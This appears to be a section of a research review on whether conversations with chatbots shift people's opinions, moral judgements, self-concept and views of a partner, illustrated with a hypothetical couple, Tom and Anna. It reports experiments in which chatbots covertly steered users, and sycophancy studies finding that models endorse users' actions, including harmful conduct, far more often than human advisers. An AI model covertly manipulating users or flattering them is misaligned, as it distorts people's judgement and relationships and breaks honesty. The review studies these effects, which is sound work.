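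### Influence without a conversation

An AI can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had people write about social issues while an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, both people's writing and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards moved towards the AI's position.

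Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. That is about 12 points out of 100, which would put the effect of a few slanted completions in the same range as that of a nine-minute political conversation. The comparison is loose because the questions and control groups differed.

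The suggestions also changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to users writing the slanted view themselves, since expressing a view can change what the writer believes. This explanation is incomplete if, as Particle.news reports, people's opinions shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. Seeing the suggestions may have brought some arguments to mind and made others less likely to occur to them.

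*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People given a slanted writing assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote without help to agree with the assistant in their paragraph, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

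The AI-written summaries that now appear among search results can also influence readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of four debated topics. Readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the side their summary had stressed. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle.

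This could matter to someone in a strained marriage even if they never discuss the marriage with a chatbot. Tom might let an AI finish his message to Anna, and the draft might sound colder than he feels. The experiments covered public issues, so they don't show whether writing such a message would change his feelings towards her.

### Do people notice, and does a warning help?

Most people in the autocomplete experiments did not realise that the suggestions were slanted or that their opinions had changed. In the DeepMind study, participants who discussed policy with a chatbot told to argue one side rated it between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 for offering a balanced and objective perspective.

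Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants directly whether the AI had an ulterior motive, but some said unprompted that they suspected one. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who used the manipulative version and 29% of those who used the version with a list of strategies said this. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8% and 10%, not clearly different from the 2.5% for the neutral version. Direct questions would probably have uncovered more suspicion, but people seem more likely to suspect an AI that is selling something than one that gives bad advice about a friend.

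Noticing a chatbot's bias doesn't necessarily protect people from its influence. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants discussed political topics and divided a public budget with help from politically slanted chatbots. The chatbots shifted participants' budgets even when the slant opposed their politics, and those who recognised the slant were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Knowing more about AI may have reduced the influence, but the clearest evidence for this comes from one party's supporters in one of the two tasks.

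In the autocomplete experiments, the researchers also told some participants beforehand, and others afterwards, that the AI was biased. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. A smaller study, *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), found that telling people a statement came from an AI had no overall effect on whether they agreed with it.

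This is likely because a general warning advises people to be careful without identifying the slanted sentence or supplying the missing argument. A display that marks particular tactics as they appear at least identifies the slanted sentence. People can also discount an AI's tone and still remember the facts it selected.

### From paid strangers to a marriage

There are good reasons to expect smaller effects in a marriage. Participants lost almost nothing by changing their minds about an invented supplement or a stranger's quarrel, and many probably had no firm view beforehand. Tom knows Anna well and has much to lose if he misjudges her. Even in their trial, Sabour and colleagues found that people kept a good initial choice more often in the emotional scenarios (30% of cases) than in the financial ones (13%), and they attribute the difference to greater reliance on intuition.

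The experiments may also understate the danger, because ethical limits kept them mild. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, and Shen and colleagues avoided extreme situations. Participants met the chatbot only once and had no history of confiding in it. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that DeepMind is still working out how to ethically test influence on deeply held personal beliefs, and that people might be more susceptible in this area. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that remain to be studied.

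Some of the findings seem likely to carry over: a hidden aim can work without elaborate psychological tactics, and people often fail to recognise it, even when the advice concerns a friend. The size of the effect is much less likely to. A 10-point shift after one conversation could overstate the effect on a settled belief about a spouse, or understate the effect of weeks of conversations with a trusted chatbot. All three studies of hidden aims in conversation measured people immediately after the conversation, so they cannot show whether the changes lasted even a day. They recorded beliefs, preferences and small financial choices, but not whether anyone felt colder towards another person.

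## Can talking to an AI change moral values?

A value is a standard that a person applies in many moral judgements, so a chatbot can change one judgement without changing the value behind it. Suppose Tom decides, after talking to a chatbot, that Anna's forgetting his job interview was a betrayal rather than a slip. The chatbot may have changed his belief about her motives, or reminded him how much the day mattered, without changing how much he values loyalty. If he had come to value loyalty more, he would also judge other forgetful spouses more harshly, and himself when he forgets something of Anna's. An experiment that claims to show a change of value therefore has to test cases that the chatbot didn't discuss.

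The first experiments on AI and morality measured judgements, often by asking whether it is right to push a bystander into the path of a runaway tram to stop it from killing five people. On a duty-based (deontological) view, pushing him is wrong because killing an innocent person is forbidden, however many others it would save. On an outcome-based (utilitarian) view, the right act is the one with the best overall result, so he should be pushed because one death is better than five.

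Krügel and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed Americans a statement by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The 767 people in the analysis tended to side with whichever advice they had read. Yet 80% said it had not influenced them, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*. Even the answers they thought they would have given without the advice tended to agree with it. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT influenced moral decisions about as much as an expert did, but not all of them, with the exceptions including decisions based on negative emotions.

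### The 53-person study

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 54 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. Participants rated eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful. In another, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly.

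After rating each event, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating without saying so. It argued for a stricter view if the rating was below 5, a more lenient view if the rating was above 5, and one of the two at random if the rating was exactly 5. In the other four rounds, a control chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the event again, and 47 of them rated the events a third time about two weeks later.

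The table shows the average ratings of the 26 people who had conversations of every kind and completed the follow-up.

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants also rated how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. The results were mixed, although Teng and colleagues say that the effects did not extend to punishment. Across both directions of persuasion, ratings shifted slightly right after the conversation, but this shift had disappeared two weeks later. However, people the chatbot had pushed towards strictness wanted clearly harsher punishment at the follow-up than at the start.

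The evidence that participants were unaware of the chatbot's intent is indirect. Participants found the persuading chatbot and the control chatbot about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that they did not notice the persuasion. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. Krügel and colleagues' direct question about influence is a better test.

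### Did the effect grow after the conversation?

Teng and colleagues report effects of d = 0.735 to 1.576 right after the conversation and 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later (the body of the paper gives the last figure as 2.269). These would be very large effects. Their growth over two weeks would also be remarkable, since most of the shifts in political opinion in earlier experiments faded.

These effect sizes do not match the averages, though. In the lenient direction, ratings had fallen by 0.53 points at the follow-up, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point, which makes d about 0.5, not 1.04. The same calculation gives about 0.45 right after the conversation. In the stricter direction, it gives about 0.95 at both points.

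The figures published as Cohen's d closely match the standard deviation of participants' changes, which can be calculated from the average changes, the number of people and the p-values. The paper probably mislabels them. If so, the apparent growth means that people's changes became more varied over the two weeks, not that the effect became stronger.

The average shifts were slightly larger after two weeks, but the researchers' tests found no difference between those ratings and the ones given right after the conversation. An effect could grow if people kept thinking about the arguments. Regression to the mean could also make it appear to grow: people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one next time, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. When Teng and colleagues checked for this, ratings that started above 5 in the neutral condition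 did not change during the session, so regression does not explain the immediate effect. But those ratings fell over the next two weeks, while ratings of the events that the chatbot had discussed held steady, so the lenient effect shrank relative to the neutral condition.

In the within-person design, each participant serves as their own comparison. This removes stable differences between strict and easy-going people, so a small study can detect modest changes. The design also makes effect sizes harder to interpret, because there are several standard deviations to divide by. In the table's two rows for the persuading chatbot, each score averages a person's ratings of up to four events. That person had first rated all of those events on the same side of the scale or at its midpoint, so the scores vary little. In a pilot study, ratings of a single event had a standard deviation of about 2.4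 points. Dividing by that figure gives immediate shifts of about d = 0.5 towards strictness and 0.16 towards leniency.

With only 26 people, an estimate also has to be fairly large to be statistically significant, so significant estimates tend to be too high. Nor does the comparison with neutral chats show how much of the shift came from persuasion, since five minutes of thinking about an event might soften an extreme judgment anyway.

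### Were these changes of value?

The chatbot's instructions suggest that it mostly changed how people saw each event. The instructions told it to make participants stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm, neglected alternatives and the duties of the wrongdoer's role, and more lenient by bringing up motives, pressure and whether the damage was reversible. Such points should affect how someone judges an event even if their values stay the same. For example, learning that the manager's relative had been promised the job years ago might make her promotion look less bad to someone who still cares just as much about fairness.

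The same people also became stricter about some events and more lenient about others. A general change in their standards would more likely have moved their ratings in one direction. They might have changed several values at once, but the study could not show this because they rated only the eight original events. It shows that a chatbot can change moral judgements, probably for at least two weeks, but it does not establish a change in the "moral values" mentioned in its title.

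### Chatbots built on a moral principle

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to testing a general standard. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from duties and one from outcomes. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 15,985 exchanges in total.

Participants judged 20 dilemmas. In ten, a harmful act brings a large benefit, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so the act is wrong under both principles. The outcome score is the share of low-benefit harms a person rejects minus the share of high-benefit harms they reject. The duty score is the share of high-benefit harms they reject divided by 1 minus the outcome score. Someone who rejects nine of the ten low-benefit harms and six of the ten high-benefit harms has an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.6 =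 0.3 and a duty score of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. With separate scores, researchers can tell whether a person has come to care more about results or less about rules.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with a chatbot and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone again. Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the duty-based chatbot scored higher on duty (d = 0.90) and lower on outcomes (d = 0.98) than those who had talked to the outcome-based one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, although the gap in duty scores had shrunk by about two fifths.

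These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots pushing in different directions. The second experiment, with 274 people, added a group that used no AI. Compared with that group, the duty-based chatbot raised duty scores by d = 0.77 and the outcome-based chatbot raised outcome scores by d = 0.67.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants internalised the principles. A consistent shift across 20 dilemmas is better evidence for this than a shift on a few events. But the follow-up used the same dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot, so some may just have remembered their verdicts. New dilemmas would have tested the conclusion better.

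The second experiment did include new questions, which asked participants to rate 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The duty-based chatbot appeared to lower support for nearly all of them, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot showed no such effect. The researchers had predicted this difference, reasoning that people who focus on duties may avoid endorsing any change that could violate a moral rule, while people who focus on results can still disagree about what the results will be.

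This spillover, however, is an indirect effect, calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on duty scores by the link between duty scores and policy views. Random assignment supports a causal claim only for the chatbot's effect on duty scores. The link between duty scores and policy views is a correlation, and religion, for instance, could affect both a person's duty score and their view of abortion. A general tendency to say no would also produce this correlation, since a person who rejects every act in the dilemmas gets the highest possible duty score.

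### Asking about values directly

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values themselves. They asked 200 Americans to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when your partner prefers to stay. Before writing their second piece of advice, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma.

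After each dilemma, participants completed a standard questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which they read short descriptions of people with different priorities and rated how similar they were to each one. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than those who had read the text (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The main change was that they attached more importance to their own success and standing, while their concern for others hardly fell.

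The difference had disappeared by the end of the next dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, so this was not a change of value in the full sense. Rahman and colleagues describe it as a change in which values are active during a decision. That can still matter if the decision is hard to undo, because someone who accepts the job during those ten minutes may still be bound by that choice long after their priorities have returned to normal. It is unclear how much the chatbot itself contributed, because the conversations also gave people about four more minutes to think.

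Longer-lasting shifts may be possible. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which exercises aimed at particular values had small to medium effects. They also cite a 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

### Why one effect faded within a week

A chatbot can also change someone's attitudes by appealing to the values they already have. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tested this approach, known as moral matching, on attitudes to transgender people. They assigned 2,877 Americans to either a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o or no conversation. They gave the chatbot each person's answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns and told it to argue in those terms, for example by stressing equal treatment to someone who cared most about fairness.

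Right after the conversation, support for transgender people was higher by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, and warmth towards them was 4 to 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. A week later, after adjustment for dropouts, none of the effects was distinguishable from zero. The estimate for warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7, and the estimate for willingness to act, such as signing a petition, fell by about four fifths. The estimate for agreement with transgender rights barely changed, but more than half the participants had dropped out by then, so the study could no longer detect an effect that small.

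The matching was imperfect, because the chatbot relied mainly on fairness in about nine conversations out of ten, whatever the person's own priorities. Closer matches were associated with larger immediate gains in warmth, but Crabtree and colleagues did not assign matching at random. Arguments framed in values a person does not share may backfire, as they did in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), in which 336 people discussed defence spending with a chatbot.

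The amount of conversation may explain part of the difference in durability. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' first experiment averaged about 49 exchanges with the chatbot, compared with six in the prejudice study. The subject probably matters too. Crabtree and colleagues ran their study in November 2024, around an American election in which transgender rights were a prominent issue, so participants had long-standing views and were likely to hear opposing arguments during the following week. People are unlikely to spend a fortnight hearing arguments about a stranger who insulted his wife's cooking, so they have little reason to change a new verdict on him. The studies differ in all these ways and in size, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

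## Can talking to an AI change personality?

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. They measure these with questionnaires in which people rate statements such as "I am someone who is relaxed and handles stress well". A shift in these scores counts as a change in personality only if it lasts. The evidence is stronger if friends, relatives or colleagues also see the change, because people's answers about themselves can shift when only their self-image has changed.

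### How fast traits change when people try

According to Hudson et al. (2018), about 85 to 95% of people want to move towards the socially desirable end of each of the Big Five personality traits. Wanting to change is often not enough, but therapy and training can help.

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) pooled 207 studies that tracked traits during an intervention, mainly psychotherapy. Scores changed by 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks, whereas average scores differ by only 0.02 standard deviations from one year of age to the next. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion, and the kind of therapy made little difference. The changes lasted after treatment ended. People with anxiety disorders changed the most, perhaps partly because many people start therapy when they feel unusually bad and would have recovered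 somewhat anyway. However, the review also found changes in true experiments and in programmes for non-patients.

*Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) followed 165 healthy adults through an eight-week course in Heidelberg. They met in small groups for two hours a week and had daily tasks in between, such as exercises in managing emotions and planned social contact. Their average score for emotional stability rose from about 2.9 to 3.25 on a 5-point scale, roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. Those who answered again a year later still averaged 3.3. Extraversion rose less, and about half of that gain was gone after a year.

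The participants also took a reaction-time test of how readily they associated themselves with words like "calm". Extraversion improved on this test, but emotional stability did not. Automatic associations may change more slowly than deliberate self-descriptions, and the test was less reliable than the questionnaire. But the participants had also paid a fee and practised for weeks in the hope of becoming calmer, and Küchler and colleagues note that questionnaires are more open to demand effects than indirect tests.

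### A coaching app with a chatbot

The best evidence that a chatbot can help change a personality trait comes from a randomised trial of PEACH, a Swiss smartphone app, with 1,523 adults (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021, *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*). Each participant chose a trait to increase or decrease. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, a later paper on the programme, reports that the most popular goals were to become less prone to negative emotions (27%), more conscientious (26%) and more extraverted (25%).

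For three months, participants exchanged messages with the chatbot twice a day. It taught them about the trait, set small tasks, gave feedback and encouraged them. According to *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, the app is designed to show people the gap between how they are and how they want to be, build on their strengths, get them to reflect on their assumptions, and have them practise new behaviour outside their comfort zone.

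Participants who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of d = 0.52, and those who wanted less of one reported a decrease of d = 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners saw a smaller increase (d = 0.35) in people trying to increase a trait. For people trying to decrease a trait, the change they saw (d = 0.22) could have been due to chance. University of Zurich's *Smartphone App to Change Your Personality* points out that most of this group wanted to become less emotionally vulnerable, which is harder for others to see. Both participants and observers still reported the changes three months after the coaching ended.

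The observers' ratings make this much better evidence than questionnaires alone, though a partner who knew that someone was working on their extraversion may have been more inclined to see progress. The trial also had no long-term comparison, because the control group got the app after only a month and nobody was still untreated at the final follow-up. The university says it was unclear whether the changes were permanent or a temporary fluctuation.

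PEACH is also very different from the chatbots that people now talk to about their marriages. Stieger, Nißen and colleagues (2018) published the plan for the trial, *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, four years before ChatGPT appeared. No comparable trial with a current language model seems to exist yet. Such a model could respond more flexibly to what a person says, but it might be less persistent than a programme that sets a task every day.

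The bigger difference is that PEACH users had chosen what to change. *Volitional Personality Development*, by Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues, defines personality change interventions as structured ways of helping people change in line with goals they endorse. Someone who complains to a chatbot about his wife has no such goal and does no daily exercises. The trial shows that traits can change within months when a person works at it, but not that a chatbot can change them without the person meaning to change.

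### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary chatbot changes how people see themselves. They drew on earlier research in which two people's descriptions of their own personalities became more alike after one conversation.

The 92 American participants first rated themselves from 0 to 100 on 20 traits, 12 good (such as generous, cheerful and organised) and eight bad (such as selfish, cranky and jealous). The researchers had picked traits that are likely to shift during a short interaction. Half then talked to GPT-4o about personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, and half about impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated themselves again afterwards.

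To measure the chatbot's personality, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. Participants' average ratings of the chatbot's traits correlated at 0.95 with the model's own, although a model's answers about itself can differ from how it comes across in conversation.

The researchers then added up the gaps between each person's 20 ratings and GPT-4o's, before and after the conversation. The gap shrank by an average of about 1.3 points per trait. It shrank by 1.8 points in the personal group and by 0.8 in the impersonal group, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A typical rating moved up or down by about 8 points between the two questionnaires, so most of the movement was unrelated to GPT-4o.

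Li and colleagues report an overall shift of d = 0.51, which is the average shift divided by the spread of the shifts. Most people's shifts were small. Dividing the average shift by how much people differed in their distance from GPT-4o instead gives only d = 0.22 for the personal group and 0.09 for the impersonal group.

The paper concludes that people's self-descriptions move towards the chatbot's traits in personal conversations but not in impersonal ones. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026) in an analysis that adjusted for conversation length. Without that adjustment, the published averages imply a p-value of about 0.06, so the result is fragile.

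Longer conversations went with larger shifts (a correlation of 0.25), but participants could stop at any point after five minutes and ten exchanges, so those who stayed may have been more absorbed from the start. People whose ratings moved further towards GPT-4o's also enjoyed the conversation more. The researchers suggest that people who have become more like the chatbot can read it more accurately, which gives them a pleasant sense of seeing the world in the same way. But the researchers took all of these measures after the conversation, so the enjoyment could equally have come first and led people to rate themselves more kindly.

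### Did people copy the chatbot or just feel better?

GPT-4o rated itself favorably, giving itself between 9 and 17 points on the bad traits and at least 65 on every good one. For most traits, then, people's self-ratings would move in the same direction whether they became more like the chatbot or simply thought better of themselves.

The two explanations predict opposite changes on four good traits where participants had started clearly above GPT-4o. These ratings should have fallen if people were copying the chatbot and risen if they just felt better about themselves. The table shows two traits on which both explanations predict the same change, followed by these four.

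| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Cranky | 13.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Two of the four fell and two rose, mostly by less than a point, so the averages don't favour either explanation. Ratings fell on all eight bad traits, by about 4 points on average, which is the clearest pattern in the full list.

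The personal topics could have caused this without any influence from GPT-4o's personality. They included an accomplishment the participant was proud of and the things they were most grateful for. Writing about these in a diary might also make people feel less cranky, but the experiment had no group that wrote about them without an AI.

A stronger test would randomly assign people to chatbots with different personalities. If those who talked to a gloomy, disorganised chatbot then described themselves as gloomier and less organised, a pleasant chat could not explain the change. Such an experiment is feasible. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports that researchers could measure and shape the personalities chatbots display, using a personality test they developed on 18 models.

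### Do users become more alike?

If millions of people moved towards the same chatbot's traits, they would also become more like each other. Li and colleagues looked for this convergence by comparing every pair among the 46 people who had discussed personal topics. The average gap between two people's self-descriptions shrank by about 5%, or 1.3 points per trait (d = 0.31).

The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The test treated the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 people as separate observations, but each person appears in 45 pairs, so one person who changed a lot would affect all 45. The greater similarity could also come from people rating themselves more favourably. For example, if people generally rated themselves as less jealous, those whose scores were already low would have little room to drop, and the others' scores would move closer to theirs.

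The researchers worry that the effect could build up over long use and erode cultural differences. This is still a guess, because all their participants lived in the United States and talked to the chatbot only once.

### From self-description to personality

Even if people did copy the chatbot, the experiment would show only a change in self-concept. Participants rated themselves straight after the conversation, before they had a chance to behave differently, and nobody else rated them. Li and colleagues regard the shifts as temporary. Of the people who discussed personal topics, 72% said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

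To show that talking to a chatbot changes personality, researchers would have to randomly assign people to talk with a particular kind of chatbot for weeks or months, then follow them for months afterwards. They would also need ratings from partners or colleagues who did not know which chatbot the person had used, and records of behaviour, such as how often someone starts a conversation or misses a deadline. If Tom called himself outgoing after talking to an outgoing chatbot for six weeks, but still avoided every party, only his self-concept would have changed.

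A changed self-concept can still matter, because people set goals that fit how they see themselves. Someone who comes to see himself as outgoing may accept an invitation he would once have refused, and enjoy it. He may also misjudge himself. Li and colleagues give the example of a socially indifferent person who comes to believe he is as enthusiastic as his chatbot, and then gets into conflict with people who see no enthusiasm in him.

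### Could years of use change personality?

The case that talking to an AI could change personality is still theoretical. *How Human Personality Will Change With the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Mayer, 2025) argues that AI is likely to affect everything from people's emotional responses to their self-concept. It draws on studies of earlier technologies and of how people use AI now. Some people take advice from an AI coach, while others turn to AI for company and may spend less time with other people. Workers who hand tasks to an AI may produce better work while their own thinking skills decline.

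Whether losing a skill counts as a change in personality depends on the definition. Mayer defines personality broadly, to include motives, skills and self-concept as well as traits. A person who can no longer write a good letter unaided has lost a skill, but could be just as conscientious and sociable as before.

The usual theory is that change in traits, in the narrower sense, builds up from behaviour. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* describes the steps: a new role or situation makes people act differently, repetition turns this into a habit, the habit spreads to other situations, and eventually the trait itself changes. In Tom's case, this would mean getting used to taking every irritation to the chatbot instead of raising it with Anna, then avoiding difficult conversations at work and with friends, and eventually becoming more withdrawn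 in general.

The step from one situation to others is the weakest part of this argument. Tom could develop a firm habit of confiding in a chatbot and still behave the same everywhere else. Jackson and Wright (2024), in *The process and mechanisms of personality change*, also stress that some forces keep personality stable. Tom's job and friends, for example, would keep rewarding his old behaviour. Even major life events, which change daily life far more than a chatbot does, have no consistent effect on traits. Four reviews of the research found some effects, but few of the same ones.

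Comparing the personalities of heavy and light users would not show whether talking to an AI changes personality. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which "dark" personality traits predicted who used AI more. If heavy users are more callous than others, they may have been that way before they started using AI.

Most of the 301 technology experts canvassed by Imagining the Digital Future in the winter of 2024–25 nonetheless predicted that adapting to AI would change people's "native capacities and behaviors" in deep and meaningful or even dramatic ways within a decade. These were opinions from a selected group, and they concerned qualities such as empathy, complex thinking and a sense of purpose, not scores on personality questionnaires.

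## What happens to someone's view of a partner when an AI takes their side?

A marriage can suffer without any change in either spouse's values or personality. After a quarrel, it may be enough for one spouse to become surer of being right and less willing to apologise. Several experiments have measured how a chatbot taking a person's side affects their judgement of a conflict, their satisfaction with other people and their repair intention, which is their stated willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

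### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often chatbots endorse what users have done or plan to do. They put 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 language models and compared the replies with advice people had given on the same questions, mostly popular Reddit comments. Among replies that took a clear stance, the models endorsed the user's action 87% of the time, compared with 39% for the human advisers.

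The researchers also used 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In a third test, the models responded to 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a signature or deceiving someone. They endorsed the conduct 47% of the time on average, again counting only responses that took a clear stance.

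The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. The 47-point gap treats the human rate as zero, although the paper reports no human replies to the harmful statements. For ordinary advice, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as humans did (87% against 39%). An earlier version of the paper gave the headline figure as 50%.

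In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, most replies to the advice questions took no clear stance. Across all replies, including these, the average model openly endorsed the user about 25% of the time, compared with 12% for human advisers. It openly objected only 3% of the time, compared with 19% for humans.

The human advisers were strangers or professional columnists, who may have been blunter than a friend would be. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

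### Chats about real conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. The first two used four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one, a man reveals his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants imagined they had written the post, then read either a supportive reply or a critical one that followed the forum's verdict. They rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the damage on 7-point scales.

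In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions also had instructions to be polite and empathic, and to suggest an apology or any other step only if the user asked about it.

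The table shows how the average ratings after a supportive AI differed from those after a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

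The differences were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already have firmer opinions about their own quarrels. They were still considerable given that each person had only one short chat. The published margins of error imply a Cohen's d of about 0.6 for the sense of being right and 0.26 for the intention to repair the relationship.

In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. The tone of the reply made no clear difference to participants' judgements. Neither did whether it was labelled as written by an AI, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

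Participants rated the supportive replies as better, trusted the supportive AI more and were more willing to use it again. In written comments, 7% of those with a supportive AI described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those with a critical one.

These results need some caution when applied to a marriage. The researchers chose ambiguous, fairly mild conflicts for the live chats to avoid causing distress. Only one of the four types of conflict involved a romantic partner, such as one who is upset about a visit to an ex's art show, so roughly 200 of the 800 participants would have discussed one. The researchers asked people to judge their own behaviour but did not ask how they felt about the other person. Tom could become convinced that he was right to complain about the forgotten interview and still be just as fond of Anna.

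### Praise or a lack of criticism?

In the experiments, people held different views after talking to a supportive chatbot than after talking to a critical one. Because participants gave ratings only after the conversation, the results don't show which chatbot changed their minds. If the average ratings differed by one point, praise could have raised the average from 4 to 5, criticism could have lowered it from 5 to 4, or each could have contributed part of the gap.

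This problem is worse in the live chats because they had no outside verdict on who was at fault. The critical chatbot had instructions to find every user in the wrong, including those who had behaved well, so some of that group's greater willingness to apologise may have come from undeserved guilt. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and report that people often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval.

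A later paper that Cheng and Lee also worked on, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did use a neutral chatbot. It compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because language models tend to affirm users, the researchers used a second step to remove any validating phrases from the neutral version's replies.

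In a preregistered test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not increase participants' blame towards the other person in a conflict or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. This result is as important as the finding by Cheng and colleagues, because turning someone against a spouse would normally involve both changes. If the two groups were about equal in size, the test would usually have detected an effect of d = 0.17, which is well below the differences in the live chats. It could have missed a smaller effect, and it did not examine repeated conversations.

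Both papers can be right. A person may feel more justified after talking to a supportive chatbot than after talking to a critical one, yet blame the other person no more than after a neutral conversation. The papers also asked different questions, and a person can feel right about their own conduct while understanding why someone else is hurt.

Another result from Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that a lack of criticism explains part of the difference. In a three-week trial, they tested a challenging chatbot alongside the sycophantic and neutral ones. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not clearly more certain than those who used the neutral one.

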